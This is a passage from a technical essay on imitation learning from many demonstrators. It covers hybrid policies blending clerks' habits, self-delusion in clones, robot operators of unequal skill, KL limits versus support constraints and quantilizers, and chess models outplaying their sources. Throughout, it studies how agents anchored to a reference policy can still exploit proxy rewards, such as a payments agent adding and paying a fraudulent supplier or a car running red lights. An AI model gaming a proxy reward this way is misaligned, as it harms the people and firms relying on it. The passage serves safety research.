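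Drawing one person per episode protects against hybrids, but mixing people at every step gives some protection against a single bad demonstrator. As with the careless game player, the penalty for copying an outlier is larger when the policy blends people again at every step.

### When memory keeps the clerks apart

The designers don't have to program a draw. A clone that receives the whole episode so far can work out which clerk it is following. After a history $h_t$ of earlier situations and actions, the best prediction weights each clerk by

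$$P(i\mid h_t)\;\propto\; w_i\prod_{k<t}p_i(a_k\mid s_k).$$

Once the policy has added the supplier, it puts all the weight on clerk A, who never pays. Multiplying the predictions for successive steps gives $P_{\text{episode}}$, so a perfect clone with a complete memory behaves exactly like a policy that draws one clerk at the start.

The hybrid returns if the agent's memory is incomplete. Suppose the invoice arrives a week later, in a new session whose record doesn't include the supplier's addition to the list. The policy's input then contains a listed supplier and an invoice, but nothing that favours either clerk, so the policy pays half the time.

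It can also return if the clerks' habits overlap. Suppose clerk B adds a supplier in 5% of cases, to cover for A, and always leaves that supplier's invoices to someone else. After an addition, there is a 1 in 21 chance that the policy is following B. A clone that has learned B's usual habit of paying, but not this rare exception, will pay in those cases, so it adds and pays in one episode in 40.

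Even without overlap, the clone has to generalise from a limited number of records. If it assigns payment a probability of one in 1,000 after an addition, the hybrid's overall probability is one in 2,000.

| How the policy combines the clerks | Probability of adding and paying | Divergence if the agent always does so |
|---|---|---|
| New draw at every step | 1/4 | 1.4 nats |
| One clerk per episode, or perfect memory | 0 | infinite |
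| Memory, but the record omits the addition | 1/4 | 1.4 nats |
| Memory, but clerk B sometimes adds suppliers | 1/40 | 3.7 nats |
| Memory, but a small error in the model | 1/2,000 | 7.6 nats |

A budget of 10 nats covers every row except the second.

The result is worse if the log doesn't record who did what. Across the office, payment follows addition all the time, with a different clerk doing each step. A model trained on the combined log would learn this as the normal sequence, and an agent could do both steps while adding almost no KL divergence. The sequence is safe in the office because two people take part in it.

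Memory also gave mixed results on the robot tasks, where Gandhi and colleagues tried a network that remembers earlier steps. With the round nut, adding demonstrations from the least compatible operator lowered this network's success rate only from 14.7% to 13.3%, but the rate still fell from 43.3% to 8.7% in the hammer task and from 30.7% to 10.7% with a square nut. Their model with a separate component for each of the two operators generally did worse than the ordinary one. Some of the loss with the square nut may be due to skill, because the least compatible operator there came from a less proficient group. The datasets (25 demonstrations plus five in the hammer task) may also have been too small to teach a network to tell two people apart.

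### An imitator's own actions as evidence

A clone with memory treats its own earlier actions as if one of the demonstrators had taken them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. When the model has to act without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. But in the recordings the chosen box always held the prize, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half.

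Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They correct it by treating the imitator's actions as interventions, so the consequences of those actions count as evidence about facts the imitator didn't know when it acted, but the actions themselves don't.

They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. The expert knew which one and chose it 60% of the time. In two of the three printed runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that treated its own choices as if the expert had made them mostly repeated a wrong choice. All three runs with the remedy moved towards the best machine. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ran a similar problem for 2,000 rounds in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In some settings the clone kept repeating its first choice and was right only a fifth of the time, no better than chance. In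 several simulated control tasks, cloning worked worse with access to the history than without it.

The payments assistant could make this mistake too. Suppose 90% of applicants are genuine suppliers, and clerk A phones each applicant and adds only the genuine ones. If the records omit the calls, a clone of A will add about 90% of applicants at random. Every supplier on the list in A's records is genuine, so the clone will then treat its own entry as proof that a supplier is genuine, even though about one in ten of those it added is fraudulent.

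Never using the agent's own actions as evidence would prevent self-delusion, but it would also undo the benefit of memory and bring back the two-clerk hybrid. If the policy didn't update its probabilities after adding a supplier, each clerk would stay at one half, and the policy would again add and pay in a quarter of episodes.

The two cases differ in what is hidden. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden facts that affect both the expert's actions and how the world responds. Its example is a driver who slows down because the forecast mentions ice. A car that imitates such drivers without seeing the forecast could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. The paper distinguishes such facts from hidden variables that affect only the expert's choices. Which clerk the policy is following affects only the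 choices, since the invoice is the same either way, but whether the supplier is genuine is a fact about the world. So the agent should use its past actions to stay with one clerk's habits, and ignore them when estimating whether the supplier is real.

Records alone generally don't show which hidden variables are of which kind. Ortega and colleagues address this by asking an expert what they would have done in the situations the imitator reaches. This requires the demonstrators to be available during training, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem.

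Language models also tend to repeat errors that appear earlier in their own output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers over many turns, and edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

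Their Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show it, even when the whole history was wrong. That result may not extend to harder tasks. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that performance fell by 10–20% when failed attempts were in the context. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect. In *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), mistakes in the context cut the performance of three leading models by 38% in maths and 40% in coding. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoned before answering. The strongest current models are newer than any of these.

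These results fit the idea that a model trained on other people's text treats an error as a sign that the author makes errors. They don't prove it, because copying from the context would produce much the same results. Either way, a careless action in the record makes another one more probable under the reference policy, so an agent anchored to that policy is penalised less for taking it.

### What a model of many people might contain

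How well a model distinguishes between individual people depends on what it has learned from them, which is largely unknown. The three possibilities below are speculative, and each is probably too simple.

The model may contain something like separate people. It would use the history to identify the demonstrator and then behave as that person would. It would rarely blend several people as long as the history was informative, and a little further training would produce a slightly different person. If this were right, the designers could learn most of what they need to know by checking the demonstrators one by one.

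It may instead contain a blend, in which each demonstrator is a point in a continuous space of kinds of people. The points in between would represent people who never existed, such as someone halfway between clerks A and B. Most of them might be sensible, but nobody has observed their behaviour.

Or the model may consist mainly of shared components. It would store one copy of how to add a supplier and one of how to pay a supplier, along with some knowledge of which people do each. This would store many people's behaviour efficiently and let the model imitate combinations of skills and opinions that never occurred together in its training data. It is also the most worrying possibility for an anchored agent, because training on a proxy reward might only have to weaken the knowledge of who does what to produce an agent with every demonstrator's abilities and fewer of their individual limits.

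A simple test for the clerks would be to start an episode as A would and measure the probability the model gives to B's next step. A low probability would be evidence against shared components with weak labels, at least in situations like those in the records.

### How much variety helps

If hybrids come from differences between demonstrators, one response is to ask people to work in the same way. Gandhi and colleagues built a tool that does this. It scores each new action a in situation s against the policy trained on the original operator:

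$$M(s,a)=1-\min\!\left(\frac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\;1\right).$$

The constant λ sets how large a difference counts as complete disagreement. This formula applies only in familiar situations. If five copies of the original policy disagree with one another, the situation counts as new and every action scores 1.

Using the score to discard incompatible actions from existing data helped in most cases. In the square nut task, the policy trained with the least compatible operator's data improved from 27.3% to 37.3%, close to the original 38.7%. In the hammer task, it stayed at 4.0%.

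Showing people the score while they worked helped more.

| Task | Original policy | After adding people without guidance | After adding people with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in drawer | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg from pan to plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

The original operator in the egg task tilted the pan forwards. In one attempt shown in the paper, the new person had tilted it sideways, and the resulting policy moved both sideways and forwards before failing.

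The egg result probably overstates the benefit of guidance. The study had only four participants, and all worked without guidance first, so they had more practice by the time they received it. The same applies to the hammer task. In the round-nut study, 16 people were randomly assigned to one condition or the other, and the difference was 6.1 percentage points.

The score measures agreement with whoever came first, which is a drawback for safety. If the original operator is careless, a careful newcomer will look incompatible. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. When people disagree about whether milk or cereal goes into the bowl first, their tool would steer everyone towards the first person's preference.

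Making everyone work alike can also go too far. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured how much the shapes of a robot's paths vary within a set of demonstrations. They line up the paths at the target, remove differences of scale and speed, and calculate

$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j,$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the shapes vary and the sum is their total variance. In one simulated task, nearly identical approaches scored 2.90. Wide detours from every direction scored 3.67, but equally wide detours from a single direction scored only 3.00.

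For policies trained from scratch in simulation, success rose with variety up to a point and then fell. Too little variety left the robot unable to recover when the starting position changed, and too much left it without a clear route to follow. The best amount of variety shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. On a real arm stacking cubes, success peaked at a score of about 3.3. In two easier real tasks, placing a toy in a basket and opening a drawer, more variety only lowered success, as it did in simulation for π0.5, a large model already trained on other robot data.

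The π0.5 result is the most relevant to reference policies because they often start from a large pretrained model. It suggests that extra demonstrators with different habits may add more conflict than useful coverage. However, Luo and colleagues measured task success, not harm, and a program generated the variety in the simulations.

The kind of variety matters as well. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that different paths are often meaningful strategies worth keeping, while differences in speed mostly confuse the learner. When they removed the speed differences and kept the paths, performance improved by 15%, the gain they would expect from 2.5 times the pretraining data.

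### The case for hybrids

Many researchers want agents to combine behaviour from different recordings. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list "compositionality" among the desirable properties of methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings. If one recording shows a good start and another a good finish, an agent can join them and do better than either. Blending several predictions can also help. Lazzati and colleagues found that action chunking works partly because it behaves like an ensemble of predictors, and a crowd can sometimes outplay its own members at board games.

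Hybrids could also be safer than the people they come from. Suppose one clerk always phones about changed bank details but never checks for duplicate invoices, and another checks for duplicates but never phones. A hybrid that does both is safer than either clerk. Step-by-step mixing produces that hybrid in a quarter of episodes, but in another quarter it produces one that does neither.

The reward determines which of the two hybrids the agent prefers, because both carry the same penalty of 1.39 nats. Stitching methods select the combinations that score well, and a proxy reward for speed favours the hybrid that skips both checks over the careful one. The argument for stitching is therefore strongest when the reward already captures the harm, while anchoring is meant for cases where the reward doesn't.

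Hybrids are also less worrying when the harm of each step does not depend on the other steps. A sequence of harmless steps is then harmless, provided that each step remains harmless in the new situations the hybrid reaches. With clerks A and B, only the combination is harmful. The designers could separate the two roles, as the firm does, by building one agent from A's records and another from B's and giving each access only to its own part of the payments system. This would also rule out useful hybrids of A and B, but no agent could pay a supplier it had added itself, however probable its reference policy made the payment.

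## Robot operators of unequal skill

Robot operators differ in skill as well as habits. Researchers usually pool demonstrations from several operators because one expert rarely has time to record enough. A weak operator who never does anything reckless can still make a reference policy worse, because designers then have to select more strongly for skilled behaviour from that policy.

### Six operators and 300 demonstrations

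Most of the evidence comes from robomimic, a collection of recordings that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms. Two were experienced (the "better" group), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Each recorded 50 demonstrations of every task, or 300 per task in total. For comparison, a single experienced operator recorded 200.

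Mandlekar and colleagues then trained clones on different parts of the data. One kind of clone receives only the current situation, and the other also remembers recent steps. The effect of skill is clearest in a task called Square, in which the robot picks up a square nut and places it on a rod.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
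| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and okay | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

A clone trained on 300 demonstrations from six people was less successful than one trained on 200 from a single expert. But the effect of adding weak operators to good ones depended on whether the clone had memory. Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's lowered the memoryless clone's success by 12 points and raised that of the one with memory by 7. A likely reason is that recent movements help a clone identify whose style it is following, as they did with the two clerks. Memory raised success by about 5 points with the single expert's data and 25 with the six operators'.

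The operators' skill mattered less when the task was easy. In the Can task, where the robot moves a drink can from one bin to another, the clone with memory succeeded at least 92% of the time whichever group of operators it copied.

### Slow operators and short time limits

The worse pair of operators completed the task in their recordings, but their clones sometimes failed. On Square, many of those failures were clones finishing after the time limit. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, found that under robomimic's limit of 25 seconds per attempt, it takes 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the worse pair to match a given number from the better pair. With a limit of 100 seconds, it takes only 1.11 times as many.

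The worse pair's demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average, and the clones trained on them were slow too. With 100 demonstrations, the worse pair's clone succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while the better pair's clone improved only from 55% to 57%. On the Can task, most of the gap remained at 100 seconds (the ratio of the success rates fell from 1.88 to 1.61), so slowness doesn't fully explain it.

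Mixing the two pairs had a cost of its own. If each demonstration kept its value in a mixed dataset, a half-and-half set for Square would need

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/1.55}\approx 1.22$$

times as many demonstrations as a set from the better pair alone. It actually needed 13% more than that, and the excess was about the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed clone succeeded in 47% of attempts, which is less than either pair's own clone.

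Guo and colleagues also found that, in datasets of 40 demonstrations, pooling the two better operators did worse on average than either kind of single-operator set. So at least part of the drop in performance comes from the operators being different, whatever their skill. Differences in speed are a plausible cause, as Shi and colleagues argued, because the training data pair the same situation with movements at two speeds.

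Slow operators also get extra weight by accident. Robomimic's standard training method samples moments from the recordings, so a longer demonstration counts for more. In the half-and-half dataset, the worse pair supplied 66% of the training material. When Guo and colleagues retrained the clones with every demonstration weighted equally, the excess was still 14%, so the weighting didn't cause it.

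Weak demonstrations that a team already has can still be useful if they are added to good ones rather than replacing them. When Guo and colleagues added 40 demonstrations from the worse pair to 40 from the better pair, success rose about as much as it would have with 18 more from the better pair.

### Working out who is skilled

Robomimic's groups depend on someone knowing how experienced each operator is. A larger project may know only who recorded what. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) showed how to estimate skill from that in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Their method, ILEED, treats a weak operator as someone who follows a good policy some of the time and otherwise acts at random:

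$$p_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

Here π* is the good policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ is operator i's skill in situation s, between 0 and 1. For continuous movements, a weak operator's actions instead spread more widely around the good action.

An operator may be good at grasping and bad at inserting, so ILEED estimates each operator's skill separately for each situation. It gives each situation a list of numbers for the abilities it requires, and each operator a matching list for the abilities they have. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and converts the total to a skill score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the good policy and both sets of lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. As the estimate of the good policy improves, it becomes easier to identify the operators who follow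 it, and their actions then count for more.

Suppose the robot has four possible actions at one point. One operator lowers the gripper 85% of the time and takes each of the other actions 5% of the time. A weaker operator lowers it 40% of the time and takes each of the others 20% of the time. An ordinary clone trained on both operators lowers the gripper 62.5% of the time. ILEED can fit the same data with skills of 0.8 and 0.2 and a good policy that always lowers the gripper, without either operator's errors.

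However, these records are equally consistent with a good policy that lowers the gripper only 85% of the time and operators with skills of 1 and 0.25. A single situation shows only that one operator is four times as skilled as the other. Comparing many situations that draw on the same abilities can show which explanation is right. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can then recover the good policy, but the proof assumes that the method already has the right description of each situation and that every operator visits every situation. In their experiments, which included robomimic, ILEED beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average.

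Real operators often make systematic mistakes. An inexperienced operator, for example, may make the same bad approach every time. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a method called LEOS-IL, which assumes that every operator draws on the same two policies, one optimal and one worse, in different proportions. An operator's skill is the share of their actions that comes from the optimal policy.

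LEOS-IL first trains a classifier to guess who acted, given a situation and an action. If the guess points to the skilled operators, the action is probably a good one. Take two operators with equal amounts of data and skills of 0.9 and 0.1. Let c be the classifier's probability that the more skilled one acted, and let f be the probability that the action came from the optimal policy. Then

$$c = 0.9f + 0.1(1-f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{c-0.1}{0.8}.$$

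A guess of 90% means that the action is certainly optimal, and a guess of 70% means that it is optimal with probability 0.75.

This calculation needs the operators' skills, which nobody knows at the start. LEOS-IL begins with random skill values and uses them to score every action. It then re-estimates each operator's skill as the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeats the process. If the estimates are all nearly equal, it restarts with new random values.

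The scores may come out reversed. The records don't show which policy is better, so they fit equally well if the optimal and worse policies are swapped. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check five of the scored actions, and reverse all the labels if most are wrong. In their tests, checking a single action worked about as well. Finally, they train an agent by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the scores, and keep refining the scores during training.

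Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and swimming robots, with six demonstrators in each test. When skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average, and the scores sorted at least 99.9% of actions correctly. The resulting agents earned at least twice the reward of agents from competing methods that also used no quality labels.

When skills ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, LEOS-IL overestimated every demonstrator's skill. For a four-legged robot called Ant, it estimated the weakest demonstrator's skill at about 0.15 instead of 0.05. Across the tasks, only 43–79% of the actions it first labelled optimal actually were. Refinement raised this to 88% or more, and the agents still beat the same competitors. But Pan and colleagues had set the refinement step to keep the top 10% of actions, which was the true share of optimal ones, and designers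 with real data wouldn't know that figure. When they kept the top 20% instead, Ant's reward fell from 5,932 to 1,756.

The demonstrators were also artificial. Each was a blend of a fully trained policy and an early version of it, so the assumption of one shared optimal policy was true by construction. Human operators can have two equally good routes to the same goal, which LEOS-IL cannot represent. Results on artificial mixtures have not always held for human data. BCQ, a reinforcement learning method, beat cloning on data from machine policies of mixed quality. But when Mandlekar and colleagues tested it on the Square data from the six human operators, it succeeded 14.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the memoryless clone.

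### Why selecting good demonstrations helps in some studies and not in others

Keeping only the best demonstrations should help if skill matters and algorithms can estimate it. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robomimic by keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the 300 demonstrations, using selection rules including episode length, smoothness, variety and estimated influence on the robot's success. No selected subset was significantly better than the full dataset after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons.

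A useful gain is still possible after the correction. The main learner, Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 79.7% of Square attempts when trained on all the data and in 82.4% when trained on the best subset. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 6.4. Some rules for choosing data also clearly beat random selection. Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 70.7% for a random half.

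At 25%, though, selecting for skill barely helped. The shortest 75 demonstrations included 60 from the better pair and only three from the worse pair, but they gave 63.0%, compared with 62.5% for a random 75. A rule that selected for variety kept 51 demonstrations from the worse pair and two from the better pair, and it did much worse, at 41.7%.

A different learner gave nearly the opposite result on the same task. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) describes a robot policy that averages over stored demonstrations and then corrects the average. With 90 demonstrations from the two better operators, the policy succeeded in 63.2% of Square attempts. With 90 from all six operators, it succeeded in 32.2%, and even with 270 from all six, it succeeded in only 51.6%.

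Wang also built a toy version of the problem, in which scripted operators had to pass a wall, grasp an object and carry it to a goal. With 270 demonstrations, training on six operators of mixed skill gave success rates 38 to 49 percentage points lower than training on one operator. The weak operators were slow and paused often, and each attempt had a 15-second limit, so some of this loss may again come from running out of time.

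The disagreement probably comes mainly from the different learners. Wang's policy averages many recorded movements, so each weak demonstration pulls the average away from the good ones. Diffusion Policy can represent several distinct ways of acting, so it averages them less. It can therefore learn something from weak demonstrations, and removing them also removes examples of unusual starting positions. The selection rules differ too. Wang used every demonstration from the better pair, whereas selecting the shortest demonstrations may mostly keep those from easy starting positions.

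The way researchers score success can also make a gain appear where there is none. Xu and colleagues first reported the best result from any point in training, with 50 attempts per evaluation. On that measure, keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they repeated the comparison with the same training seeds, but with a new evaluation seed and 200 attempts at the end of training, the selected data gave 79.5% and the full data 80.5%. Picking the best of many noisy scores favours whichever method happens to score high by chance, and robomimic's original results used the same kind of maximum.

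Large pretrained models may benefit more from selection, because their pretraining already covers much of what the extra demonstrations would teach. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each demonstration helped or hurt a model with billions of parameters. Across six tasks on real robots, training on the best-scoring two thirds of the data gave a 68.0% success rate, compared with 60.0% for the full data. The difference is 12 successes in 150 attempts, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Selecting the same amount of data by an expert-defined measure of quality gave only 47.3%, slightly less than a random selection. How good a demonstration looks to people may be a poor guide to what a model learns from it.

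None of these experiments trained an anchored agent, but they suggest that designers can be selective for other reasons. In the *CuraEval* tests, removing a random quarter of the demonstrations lowered Square success by only 3.4 points. Dropping one distrusted operator out of six would remove less data, so the agent would probably lose little usefulness.

### One closeness limit for every situation

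Operators vary more at some moments than at others. They may cross open space in many ways but all slow down in the same way just before an insertion. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but when joining a motorway some drivers merge quickly and safely while many hesitate or merge dangerously. An agent should copy people closely at the light but depart from the usual behaviour at the merge, and a single limit on how far it may depart can't allow for both.

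Suppose 10% of drivers merge well and one driver in 1,000 runs the red light. The proxy reward favours both because both save time. The table shows how often each rule would let an agent do them.

| Rule applied in each situation | Merge well | Run the red light |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.014 nats from the drivers | 15% | 1% |
| At most 1 nat | 69% | 22% |
| At most 2.3 nats | 100% | 43% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100% | 1% |
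| Stay within the support | 100% | 100% |

With a KL limit strict enough to keep the agent from running more than 1% of red lights, the agent merges nearly as badly as everyone else. Loosening the limit enough for it to merge well also lets it run 43% of red lights.

Singh and colleagues found the same two failures in a simulated maze. The recorded behaviour was consistent in the narrow corridors, where a wrong move hits a wall, and almost random in the wide rooms. With a strong penalty for departing from this behaviour, the agent wandered in the rooms and never reached the goal, and with a weak penalty it hit the corridor walls.

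They also proved a limit on what a uniform penalty can achieve. Let D(s) be the agent's divergence from the reference policy in situation s, and μ(s) how common that situation is in the data. The unevenness of the problem is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}}-\sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where the average is over pairs of situations that the agent visits. When C is large, the agent needs a strong penalty to be sure of not doing much worse than the reference policy, and a strong penalty leaves little room to do better. Even the best single setting can't avoid this trade-off.

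Their remedy is a *support constraint*, which lets the agent choose freely among the actions that people sometimes take and forbids the rest. In practice, they approximate it with a second policy that picks out actions that are common in the data but score badly, and training lowers the agent's estimate of those actions' value. The agent can then concentrate on the best of what people do where their actions vary a lot, but has no alternative to copying them where they all do the same thing. The agent reached the goal of the first maze 80% of the time. In two harder mazes with uneven noise, it scored 73 and 53, compared with 55 and 42 for the same algorithm without the change. In two mazes where the data had a systematic bias instead, the change raised the score by one point in one and lowered it by five in the other.

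The last row of the driving table shows the drawback of a strict support constraint. If a driver runs one red light in 1,000, that act is in the support, so the constraint lets the agent run every red light. A quantilizer, by contrast, can multiply an act's probability by at most 1/q. Singh and colleagues describe the goal as an agent that is "as good as the best human in each situation". With a proxy reward, "best" only means highest-scoring, and the driver who runs the red light scores highest.

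Designers could forbid actions below some minimum probability. A threshold of 1% works in this example only because good merging is more common than running the light. If one driver in 200 merged well and one in 20 ran the light, the same threshold would forbid merging well and permit running the light.

Weak operators make the support even less useful. Suppose one of six operators has a skill of 0.5 in ILEED's sense and there are 100 possible actions. That operator takes every action at least 0.5% of the time, including any disastrous ones, so the pool gives each action a probability of at least one in 1,200. The support then excludes nothing, and an agent could always take the worst action while diverging from the pooled policy by no more than 7.1 nats. This is a good argument for estimating skill before anchoring an agent, because ILEED's good policy leaves out the random errors.

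The quantilizer handles the driving example best because its cap lets common actions become certain while keeping rare ones rare. However, its factor of 1/q can still compound over a long drive.

### A skilled operator may not be a careful one

These studies all measured skill. Robomimic's groups reflect experience, and its scores count completed tasks. Guo and colleagues also measured completion time. Pan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues mostly used the reward of a simulated task. None of the studies compared operators by how often they hit something, pressed too hard or came close to an accident.

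Caution could explain the worse pair's slowness, though the evidence doesn't much favour that explanation. Those operators were beginners, and removing their pauses hardly changed the difference in length. But the measures would have treated a careful expert the same way. An operator who slows down before every contact will miss more 25-second limits, and a rule that keeps the shortest demonstrations will discard that operator's work. Even a score for smoothness can amount to a measure of speed. Xu and colleagues showed that one published smoothness measure gives the same result whatever the order of the recorded positions, and that on Square it ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length.

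Methods that infer skill can also rate a cautious operator as incompetent. Suppose two of three operators always take a risky shortcut, the third never does, and there are four possible actions. ILEED fits this data best by treating the shortcut as the good policy and the careful operator as acting at random. LEOS-IL learns a scale that separates the operators, and that scale might well measure speed. Its expert queries determine which end of the scale is better, but they can't make it measure safety instead.

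For an anchored agent, a difference in caution can easily outweigh a difference in skill. On Square, the better pair's clone with memory succeeded 66.0% of the time and the worse pair's 39.3%. With q set to those rates, the limit on hidden harm is about 1.5 times the clone's own harm for the better pair and 2.5 times for the worse pair. The worse pair would therefore give the lower limit if their clone caused less than 60% as much harm per attempt as the better pair's. The Robomimic data can't show whether it did, because they record only whether the nut ended up on the rod.

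## Crowds of players in chess and Diplomacy

Pooling several operators often made robots worse at their tasks, but in chess it can produce a player stronger than anyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on game records from Lichess, a free chess website. The networks learned only from players with strength ratings below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They were trained to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and never received the board, the rules or a reward for winning.

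The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they chose moves with almost no randomness, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the network capped at 1000. Both therefore outplayed everyone whose games they had learned from. The network capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap.

### How a low temperature holds a vote

A faithful copy of the pool couldn't do this. If every player contributes equally in every position, the copy's expected result is the average of theirs, which is never above the best player's. The improvement comes from the *sampling temperature* T, a setting that changes how a network turns its predictions into choices. If the pool gives an action the probability p(a), the network chooses that action with probability

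$$p_T(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}.$$

At T = 1 the network plays each move as often as the pool does, and as T approaches zero it always picks the pool's most common move. Picking the most common move amounts to a vote in which each player splits one vote among the moves in proportion to how often they would play each.

Suppose three players reach a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time and a particular blunder the other 60%, and each player's blunder is a different move.

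| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Pool (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 57% | 99.7% |
| Player 1's blunder | 60% | 0 | 0 | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Player 2's blunder | 0 | 60% | 0 | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Player 3's blunder | 0 | 0 | 60% | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |

The good move wins the vote even though each player usually misses it. Lowering the temperature on a model of player 1 alone would make the good move less likely, because player 1 most often plays the blunder. At T = 0.1, the model would play the good move less than 2% of the time.

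In the chess experiment, the vote mattered most in a few positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the way weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. The network still found the best move only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

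### Why the effect stopped at 1500

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think the third network failed to beat its cap because its players were too alike. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves. The spread was largest in the games capped at 1000 and smallest in those capped at 1500, even though the higher caps also let in weaker players. On this account, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, while the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random errors.

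*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this. Most tasks have only a few optimal solutions but many mediocre ones, so agents become more alike as they improve. However, the chess measurements come mainly from openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. Some of the variety in openings must also reflect players' tastes.

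*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in Maia, a set of networks that each imitate players in one rating band. At low temperatures, the weakest Maia networks appear to outplay the people they imitate. The strongest network imitates players rated 1900–1999 and is clearly weaker than they are, except in very fast games. This exception suggests a second explanation, because fast games leave players little time to think ahead. Strong players otherwise plan several moves deep, and a network that picks its move in one pass may be unable to copy this, however varied its data. Results from three rating caps can't distinguish between the two explanations.

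### Errors that people share

The vote works when the right action is the most common one in the pool. Independent errors are usually outvoted because they fall on different moves, but voting makes an error more frequent when most players share it. If all three players had made the same blunder 60% of the time, the network would have made it 60% of the time at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.1.

The main follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested this by training a language model on short texts that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. In one experiment, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made their own errors about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, and the rest were spread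 thinly across the wrong ones.

Abreu and colleagues accept that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so that voting alone isn't enough. A model can still beat all its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, they show that this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0,$$

where r(x) is an expert's average reward in situation x and g(x) is that expert's share of the data there. Broadly, each expert has to supply more of the data in the situations they handle better. In a second set of simulations, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly within their own speciality. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

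If the reward measures how well people avoid harm, the condition can easily fail, as it does when the clerk who skips phone calls leaves the most records.

Unsafe habits are probably also shared more often than chess blunders. A player who blunders loses the game, and players misread a position in different ways. A clerk who skips a check saves time and usually suffers no consequences, so everyone in a busy office may take the same shortcut. A payments assistant modelled on many clerks could therefore be reckless, even though the same method produces an excellent chess player.

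### Using the vote as a reference policy

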